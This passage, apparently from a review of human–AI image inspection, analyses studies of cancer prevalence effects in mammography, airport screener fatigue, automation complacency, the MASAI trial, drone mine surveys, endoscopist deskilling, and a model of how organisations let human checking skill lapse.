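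A shift in criterion may not be the whole explanation, because d′ also rose, from about 1.4 in the clinic to 1.8 in the laboratory. Perhaps the radiologists searched more thoroughly when they kept finding cancers, or perhaps they could concentrate better in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the cases seemed to be real patients. That is reasonable, but interruptions or time pressure could still have hurt performance there. They also explain that a cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require reading thousands of normal mammograms.

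Wolfe suggests that the rarity of cancer may account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in screening. That estimate could well be too high, because it is based on attributing the whole difference between clinic and laboratory to rarity.

### Sorting by machine

An assistant that divides images into flagged and unflagged ones changes the prevalence in both groups. With H for its hit rate and F for its false-alarm rate:

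odds of a target among flagged images = original odds × H / F

odds of a target among unflagged images = original odds × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

If the mammography software in the Swedish study were used in a population where 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist who read the flagged examinations as a separate list would see cancer 16 times as often as in the unsorted examinations, and should miss less of it. Only about 1 in 600 of the unflagged examinations would show cancer, compared with 1 in 200 before sorting.

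If a machine finds 95% of cancers and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy women, about 1 in 3,800 unflagged women has cancer. Improving the assistant therefore leaves fewer missed cancers for the operator to find, but makes each one harder to catch, because people are worst at catching rare events. Relieving operators of the flagged cases would make this worse, because an operator who read only unflagged images would hardly ever see a cancer.

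Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied how radiologists read a list where cancer is common. The radiologists read the 758 test mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and six weeks later read them again with the software's scores and marks. Two radiologists read each examination, and a discussion settled any case that either flagged. The researchers also had the decisions that other radiologists had made on the same images in ordinary screening years earlier. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the recall rates or, for the software, from the rates at which it flagged women.

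| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Test list, without software | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Test list, with software | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Software alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was on the test list. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and unconsciously began to recall women more readily. The shift in c fits this explanation, but the drop in d′ needs another. The radiologists who had originally screened the women were different people, and they knew about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, which the test radiologists did not. So the comparison with ordinary screening exaggerates how much a high-prevalence list harms discrimination, and it can't isolate the effect of prevalence on sensitivity.

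The comparison with and without software is cleaner, since the same people read the same images. With the software, their decision threshold moved towards the software's. They distinguished cancers from healthy cases better than they did without it but, by this rough measure, still worse than the software alone. The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, where almost everyone is healthy, but half the women on this list had cancer, and the shift led the readers to miss 23 more cancers.

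In the same study, the average time for both readings of an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Spending the saved time on difficult images should have made the radiologists better at judging doubtful ones, but they often dropped their suspicions about these instead. One reader withdrew 64 of 215 findings graded 3 on a five-point scale, the level for doubtful cases, and 25 of the women concerned had cancer. The other withdrew 97 of 201, and 29 of those women had cancer. Both readers rarely withdrew stronger suspicions.

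Rereading alone would change some decisions, but the two readers together changed 168 from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. The software seems to have replaced deliberation on the hard cases. In ordinary screening, this would be a good thing more often than it was here, because nearly all the women with a doubtful finding would be healthy.

### Time at the screen

The low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection over time on a monitoring task, though the two are easy to confuse. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch for a faint signal that soon disappears, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. An X-ray image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the operator decides. Rarity can also cause misses from the start of a shift, whereas the vigilance decrement takes time to develop. A break might therefore help a tired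 screener, but it would not address misses caused by rarity.

Research on vigilance began in the Second World War with studies of watchkeepers, whose performance fell markedly during a four-hour task. Later laboratory work found that much of the fall came in the first 15 minutes. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting images before they take a break or change tasks. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), this limit probably comes from vigilance research and not from studies of X-ray screening.

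Studies of screeners do find changes over time, but usually smaller or slower ones. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) analysed a test in which 66 screeners judged up to 1,000 images over as long as four hours. Detection did not fall significantly until the third hour. False alarms fell too, and the screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless bags did not measurably change. They spent less time searching each image and reported threats less often. The screeners worked without breaks. The published detection rates are not the real ones, for security reasons, so the size of the decline is unknown.

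*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline in screeners' performance over 60 minutes of a simulated task, whether or not they took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of work. The breaks did reduce distress. The 2023 paper also reports that, at a prevalence of 12.5%, false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes and the screeners kept getting faster.

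The 2023 study ran for four months at a real airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to work in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, either for up to 60 minutes at a time or for the usual 20. Average hit rates, measured through threat image projection, were almost identical, at 85.5% for the 22 screeners analysed in the long-session group and 85.7% for the 19 in the short-session group.

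In the long sessions, the hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average but declined over time when it was high. As a session went on, screeners also sent fewer bags to be searched and decided faster. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, and the average session in the long group lasted only 35 minutes. The study supports letting screeners work longer when they feel able to, but not requiring everyone to work for an hour.

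*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) covers 642,035 fictitious threats shown to 1,482 screeners, drawn from two years of records at a European airport. The hit rate fell with time even in sessions of at most 25 minutes, and it fell more steeply under a high workload. The fall was small. The paper's model implies that an increase of one standard deviation in time on task lowers a hit rate of about 87% by roughly 0.3 percentage points.

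The two field studies conflict less than they seem to. Latscha and colleagues analysed about a hundred times as many inserted threats, enough to detect a decline that the smaller study would probably have missed. Both found that performance varied much more from one screener to another than between the start and end of a screener's session. So an airport would probably gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from shortening their sessions.

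Hit rates can fall more over time when the workload is heavier. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study at another airport, by Meuter and Lacherez, in which the hit rate of screeners who judged more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The hit rate was stable with fewer images per minute.

This is encouraging for assistants, because a machine that leaves people fewer images to inspect lowers their load. It also counts against the common worry that people with less to do become bored and miss things. If boredom were the main problem, detection should have fallen most when there were few images to inspect. Buser and colleagues prefer the theory that people speed up to save effort during long, demanding tasks.

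But their screeners judged about seven images a minute on average, so even a quiet session was much busier than waiting for a machine to raise an alarm. And an airport benefits from a lighter load only if it keeps the same number of screeners. If it employs fewer, each may be as busy as before.

### What people do with the attention they save

Operators often have other tasks besides checking the machine. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes two experiments that tested the effects of relief from routine work in that situation. Participants used a simple flight simulator in which they had to keep a target centred with a joystick, watch four gauges for abnormal readings, and manage the fuel, all at once.

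In the first experiment, a computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time for 18 of the 24 participants. The other six worked without automation as a control group. People did somewhat better at the tasks they still had, which is the promised benefit, but the improvement shrank with practice. Tracking became more accurate when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and people responded faster to the gauges when it handled another task. Participants noticed between a quarter and half of the small irregularities in the automated task, depending on the task.

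In the second experiment, the computer always monitored the gauges, and another 24 people had to step in when it missed a malfunction. For half of them, it detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 out of every 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable, and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel while also watching for malfunctions it missed.

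People whose computer's performance varied soon caught over 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose computer's performance stayed constant caught far fewer. They improved when the researchers switched the automation off near the end, but still caught fewer than the other group. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who see a machine behave the same way for a while form an opinion of it early and stop revising that opinion.

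Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found the same difference in research with 40 people, after about 20 minutes with the automation. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected errors very well, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This means people using the automation could still notice its errors, but missed them when they had other tasks to do.

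Whether the participants were complacent is less clear. They were told to concentrate on the other tasks, so some neglect of the gauges may have been sensible. Better evidence of complacency comes from the 1992 experiment, in which people whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did not catch a significantly larger share of those misses than people whose computer missed only 2. People who adjusted to the error rate should have watched the worse computer more closely. But with about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference.

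These results apply less well to an operator who only reads images. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it has moved off centre, but even someone with no other task may look at a tumour and miss it.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to compare how automation affects performance when it works and when it fails. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance generally improved, but people coped less well when the automation failed. On this evidence, an organisation that measures performance only when the automation is working will tend to automate too much.

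Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, which in their view differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree. The objection is fair for a workplace such as a power plant's control room. Reading a mammogram is closer to a laboratory task, but a screening programme also involves second readers, recalls and staff shortages. A trial of a whole programme provides better evidence for that setting.

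### Relief in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI software. Two radiologists read every examination in the group without software. In the other group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the software marked suspicious spots for them. The software cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29% without increasing false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

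If radiologists had become careless about what the software missed, more women should have received a diagnosis between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, although ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a 12% reduction. The trial did establish that the rate with the software was not more than 20% higher, the limit the researchers had set for calling it no worse.

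Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all detected cancers that were found at screening rather than between rounds, as interval cancers. It can therefore rise a lot even if the number of interval cancers hardly changes. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with the software, compared with 260 and 93 without it. Screening with the software found 75 to 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next round. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, though some may have had tumours that would never have harmed them.

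The trial is still the best evidence that relief from routine reading can help. Fewer readings did not lead to a large increase in cancers that everyone missed, even though many examinations had only one reader. One likely reason is that the programme assigned a second reader to the examinations with the highest scores, rather than letting each radiologist decide how to use the time saved. A radiologist also read every examination, so a person had at least one chance to catch what the software had missed.

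We can't tell from the interval cancers how often that happened. Some of the 82 were probably visible on the screening images and others had not yet grown, and the total does not separate the software's misses from the radiologists'. The design also combined sorting with marks on the images, so a hospital that introduced the marks but kept its old reading arrangements could not count on the same result.

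### Searching for mines in Ukraine

Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines in Ukraine, uses drones to photograph land that may be dangerous. Its staff used to inspect the pictures frame by frame for mines and other explosives. Since December 2023, software has marked possible explosives, and a person confirms each mark, labels it as suspect or removes it. This review can correct false alarms, but it doesn't catch mines that the software failed to mark.

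Kyaw Lin Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* compared two survey teams for about six weeks in 2025, one with the software and one without. The organisation randomly assigned the teams different villages.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Villages covered | 11 | 4 |
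| Area covered | 1.09 km² | 0.80 km² |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Share of land confirmed as hazardous | 1.71% | 4.88% |

The two teams spent about the same time analysing images, so the software did not obviously free anyone for other work. It may still have made the analysis faster. The team with the software flew its drones for twice as long, and if it took twice as many pictures, it analysed them about twice as fast. But the study didn't count the pictures, and that team covered less land.

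Kyaw Lin Htut divides 4.88% by 1.71% and concludes that the team with the software was 2.85 times as accurate. But the percentage measures how much land a team confirmed as dangerous, not how much of the dangerous land it found. One team may have had villages with larger minefields. Each team had only two hazardous areas, so a single large field could account for the whole difference. A team would also score higher if it drew its boundaries too wide. But according to the report, accurate evidence lets surveyors draw tighter boundaries, which saves months of unnecessary clearance.

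Over a longer period of one year, the organisation used the software at 13.4% of its survey sites, and these accounted for 76.4% of the hazardous land it confirmed. This result looks more impressive but has a similar problem, because staff may have used the software mainly where they already expected mines. The figures also count some areas twice, where a clearance team analysed a field that a survey team had already mapped.

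These figures exclude explosives that both the software and the staff missed. To count those, the organisation could have both teams survey the same villages independently and compare their maps with what deminers find on the surface during clearance. It would have to leave out buried mines, which neither the software nor a person could have seen in the pictures.

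## Does working with the assistant wear down the skill needed to check it?

Years of working with an assistant may weaken the skill an operator needs to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people to deal with abnormal conditions. But people need the ordinary work to stay able to handle those conditions, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the argument.

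How well this applies to object recognition depends on what the operator still does. A radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots still looks at every mammogram and so keeps practising, unlike a pilot whose autopilot is flying the plane. Alarm-only screening at airports is closer to Bainbridge's case, because screeners no longer inspect most bags.

People use "deskilling" for three problems. An expert may lose a skill for lack of practice, a trainee who has always had an assistant may never acquire it, and someone who still has it may put in less effort because the assistant usually helps. Unaided performance is low in all three cases, so testing people with the assistant switched off doesn't show which problem they have. But the remedies differ. Effort might recover within a day, while a trainee who never learned to search has to start from the beginning.

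### Four endoscopy centres in Poland

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics record the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. However, clinics can't calculate a hit rate from this measure, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the endoscopist overlooked. The detection rate can fall either because endoscopists miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

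*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced a polyp detector in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date determined whether the detector was on or off. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

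The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the detector was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to allow time for the endoscopists to get used to the detector. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The later rates for each centre in the table are calculated from the published counts.

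| Adenoma detection rate without AI | Before the detector arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| All colonoscopies | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 14 male endoscopists | 25.2% | 22.4% |
| 5 female endoscopists | 37.5% | 22.4% |

The decline was very uneven. If the men and the women had each kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them patients of the five women. The centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues note could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This is a poor explanation for the fall in the overall average, unless the four centres together had an unusually high rate by chance in the first three months.

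The endoscopists found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. Perhaps they overlooked only small growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half in their detection rate.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

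### Were there fewer adenomas to find?

On 1 January 2022, halfway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, 734 of them with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that this extra work, rather than the AI, may have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time.

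The workload may not have grown that much, though. The study includes only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the additional ones presumably replaced screening appointments. The change in patients is a more serious problem, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for this difference because they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

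In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the trial randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI. Zhou also notes that the detection rate was low from the start. American endoscopists have a target of 35%, so the result may not apply to them.

With the AI detector on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. If they had become worse at finding adenomas without the detector, it may have made up for about half of the loss. Both rates would also be lower than before if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The data fit either explanation, and both could be partly true.

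Budzyń and colleagues favour the first and conclude from it that randomised trials of polyp detectors may make the AI look more helpful than it is. These trials compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days, their unaided detection may have dropped. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI.

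Budzyń and colleagues defend their result by pointing out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which normally raise the detection rate. They also chose a short period so that other changes would have little time to affect skill. In reply to several letters, they described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

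If the decline was real, disuse is unlikely to have caused it. As Osmani observes, three months is very little time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The endoscopists also kept practising. They did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, although the suspension of screening will have reduced their practice too.

A change in habits is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on an assistant become less motivated and less focused when they work without one. Two of them told GI & Hepatology News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior". They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopy video with a polyp detector running. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) interpret this as endoscopists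 waiting for the software's marks rather than searching systematically. Endoscopists who get used to waiting may also search less on days without AI, even though those in the Polish study could see that the detector was off.

The study of Polish endoscopists has no data on their eye movements or on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections would have suggested less effort, while equally long inspections that found fewer adenomas would have suggested worse searching or recognition, or patients with fewer adenomas.

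In another letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the decline as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably finds polyps, endoscopists may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall, including its blind spots. In their view, this shift isn't harmful in itself but becomes unsafe if the clinic doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The argument is reasonable, since software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows. But the Polish study offers no evidence that the endoscopists exposed more of the wall, and better exposure should have raised the detection rate on days without AI.

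### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed endoscopists at one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had a polyp detector, so the endoscopists worked both with and without it throughout. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, matched on patient characteristics that might affect detection.

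They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when an endoscopist does better than expected and falls when they do worse. Unaided performance improved over the three years among endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the detector arrived. It did not change significantly among those with lower starting rates.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It suggests that good endoscopists learn from the assistant's marks, while weaker ones may need additional feedback. It also contrasts the study with the Polish one, but wrongly says that the decline there was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced.

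The Japanese result is reassuring, but it does not show that the assistant taught the endoscopists anything. Endoscopists can improve over three years without AI, and the study had no group that never used it. Natural improvement could even have hidden a small loss of skill from using the assistant. The research team also included developers of the software, according to the editorial.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found in the same data that invasive cancers made up 1.8% in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look close to cancer, made up 4.6% and 3.0% respectively. They suggest that the assistant draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

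The raw numbers make this less alarming. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the Japanese researchers, reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, the rates are almost the same, at 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients. The published percentages are probably shares of all the growths found, and the AI group's percentage would be lower because it had more small growths. The gap in invasive cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. These cancers were about 2 cm across on average, and the researchers suspect that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not capture. That seems likely, because an endoscopist who is looking at the bowel wall should rarely overlook a growth of that size.

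### Removing the assistant

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger before they had a polyp detector, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies over the three periods. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more.

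| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the detector. After its removal, their odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as at the start (an odds ratio of 1.03), once the analysis allowed for differences between endoscopists. Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept part of the gain, because those who found the fewest polyps did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

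For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study therefore found no deskilling but doesn't rule out a fairly large amount.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. When the Polish endoscopists' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Japanese study does not fit this explanation well, because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall.

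The experienced Norwegians may not have come to depend on the detector, because it had not helped them. If they mostly ignored its marks, they had no reason to change how they searched. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to the smallest growths, which is where the Polish decline may have been. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is fair, although the confidence intervals overlap enough that a modest decline among experts would fit both the Polish and the Norwegian results.

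### Trainees who never acquire the skill

An expert's unaided performance can be compared with what it was before the assistant arrived, but that comparison can't show how good a trainee would have become without the assistant. The less experienced Norwegians were no worse at the end, but about a year and a half passed on average between their first and third phases. They might have improved in that time without AI, although Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group that trained without the assistant.

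None of the three studies included real beginners. The Norwegians had all done at least 100 colonoscopies, the Japanese study excluded colonoscopies by novices, and the Polish endoscopists were veterans.

Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who learn with AI won't develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The assistants are less helpful for detecting these lesions, and a trainee who learns to respond to the software's marks may get little practice at finding growths it tends to leave unmarked. The Polish detection rate did not include these lesions, and Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss could be larger if it did, because such lesions take more mental effort to find.

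Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used a polyp detector. Early-career endoscopists relied on it most and often responded to every alert. Mid-career endoscopists searched for themselves and consulted the alerts selectively, while most late-career endoscopists found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. The people who rely most on the assistant may therefore often be those who have had the least time to learn to search without it, but with only 13 interviews this is at most a plausible pattern, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They suggest that heavy reliance may hinder learning to recognise polyps unaided, but they did not test anyone's skill.

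Working with the assistant could also improve the skill. When it marks a polyp that a trainee was about to pass over, the trainee gets immediate feedback, which operators seldom get otherwise. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which the Japanese researchers cite in their reply, reports that trainees who used a polyp detector early in their training did better colonoscopies later. The effect may depend on whether trainees search for themselves before they look at the marks. Gan and Gan cite an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, in which the effect of AI on learning varied with how they used the AI.

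### What fades in pilots

Aviation has faced this problem for longer. According to Gan and Gan's summary, Casner and colleagues found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This fits an older review by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which found that unused skills fade faster on tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than on physical tasks.

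Physical skills need practice too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or time since flight school. The two studies are compatible because both kinds of skill can fade, one more slowly than the other.

If the same holds for people who inspect images, recent unaided work protects skill better than decades of experience, and searching and judging may decline before equipment handling does. But Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to fly more or less by hand, so the pilots who practised more may already have been keener or better. Operators who still examine every image are probably most at risk of losing their skill at searching unmarked areas, if they come to leave that search to the machine.

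### Why an organisation might let the skill go

Habits and lack of practice affect individual operators, but employers decide how much practice to pay for. Gan and Gan, one an economist and the other at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of that decision. They intend the model for any work in which people and an automated checker look for errors, such as reviewing software, and this description includes an operator using an object-recognition assistant.

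The model assumes that the checker and the people provide independent evidence, which adds up as in the earlier formula for two observers who pool what they know:

d′² of the pair = 0.25 + K + G

K is people's trained skill, G is the checker's contribution, and 0.25 is what untrained people manage on their own. If false alarms stay at 5%, the share of errors that people and the checker detect together equals the area under the standard normal curve below d′ − 1.645.

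A unit of skill improves detection much less when the checker is good. For people with no training, the first unit raises detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker in the illustration (G = 2.25). With the best one (G = 16), detection is already above 99%, and the same unit adds about a quarter of a percentage point. When the checker fails, that unit raises detection from 13% to 30%, whichever checker the organisation had.

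Skill also fades by 15% each period, and an organisation can replace it only by paying for training or letting people do some of the routine work themselves. The organisation chooses how much skill to maintain by minimising these costs plus the expected harm from missed errors. It knows that the checker will sometimes fail. A working checker has a 3% chance of being down in the next period, and a failure lasts about eight periods on average. With a better checker, the last unit of skill is no longer worth its cost, so the organisation keeps less skill. The table shows the outcome after the checker has worked for a long time.

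| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Trained skill (K) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

An organisation that tested its people only with the best checker running would measure a detection rate of 99.3% and would not learn that the rate falls to 21.5% when the checker first fails. Most of the damage comes early in a failure, because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once. In the meantime, it can also accept more false alarms. If it let the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, people would detect about half of the errors at the start of the failure, with no additional skill.

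In the model, giving up the checking skill is a sensible choice for the organisation if only the long-run average matters, since it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During checker failures, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to keep its people skilled. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

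A plan to retrain people after a failure doesn't help with the errors that arrive before the training takes effect. If an organisation needs a skill level K* throughout the failure, keeps a share q of its skill each period, and has to wait L periods for new training to count, it must start with at least:

K* / q^(L − 1)

If skill falls by 10% per period and the wait is four periods, the organisation needs about 37% more skill than the required level. It needs less if practice during the failure helps immediately or if trainees are already in training.

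These figures are illustrative. Gan and Gan chose the rate of fading, the costs and the frequency of failures rather than measuring them, and a period has no fixed length. The direction of the result depends mainly on the assumption that human skill and the checker can replace each other. If a tool makes expert judgement more valuable, for example because only an expert can interpret its marks, a better tool could give the organisation a reason to keep more skill. The effect also disappears if cheap training or ordinary work keeps people practised, as may have happened in Norway and Japan.

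The model's assumption of independent evidence is doubtful for object recognition, because the assistant and operator work from the same picture. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. That is reasonable when a detector crashes, but not when it runs normally and misses a knife. Nobody then starts rebuilding skill or accepts more false alarms, and the operator may see no reason to search harder than usual.

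## How should the machine's uncertainty be shown, and when should the operator see it?

A detector that misses a knife may have scored it just below the threshold. Most baggage systems show either a frame around an object or nothing, so the screener cannot see how close the score was. The designer could display the score, word the alarm more or less firmly, add an explanation, or show nothing until the screener has searched the bag. Each choice affects what operators do both when the machine is right and when it is wrong, and often helps in one case but hurts in the other.

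### Searching before the marks appear

Marks can draw the eye away from an unmarked target and end the search early, so an obvious remedy is to let the operator search first. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with students who looked for tumours pasted into normal mammograms, as in the 2017 experiments. In each condition, 100 of the 1,000 images showed a cancer. Red boxes were again correct for 60% of the cancers, misplaced for 20% and missing for 20%, and also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images.

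Twenty students did the task twice, once with the boxes shown from the start and once with the boxes shown only after they had given an answer, which they could then change. They missed 21% of cancers when the boxes came late and 29% when they came early, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The gain came mainly from images with a box in the wrong place. For cancers without a box, the order made no significant difference. When a box correctly marked the cancer, students missed more with late boxes (11%) than with early ones (6%). Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer even when a box contradicted it.

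The better order therefore depends on how often the machine is right. When the boxes appeared late, people missed 5 percentage points more of the correctly marked cancers. They missed fewer of the other cancers, by about 15 points on average if the overall miss rates give equal weight to the three kinds of image, or about 28 if those rates count every image equally. If these effects stayed the same, early boxes would become the better choice once the machine correctly marked more than about 75% of cancers on the first estimate, or 85% on the second. The effects would probably change, because people tend to rely more on a better machine, but a hospital with good software can't assume that Kunar's result carries over.

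The students also only had to say whether an image showed a cancer, not where it was. If a box marked healthy tissue in an image with a cancer elsewhere, a student who trusted the box and answered "present" got credit for a tumour they may never have seen. Kunar suspects that something like this happened, because the second look took only about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. Half a second is too short for a new search. But students who trusted misplaced boxes should also have raised more false alarms on healthy images, and they did not. Even a right answer for the wrong reason has some value, since a physical search for the wrong object may still turn up the knife.

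The second look took about 40% as long as the first. A screener with 15 seconds per image would have to shorten the first look to make time for the second.

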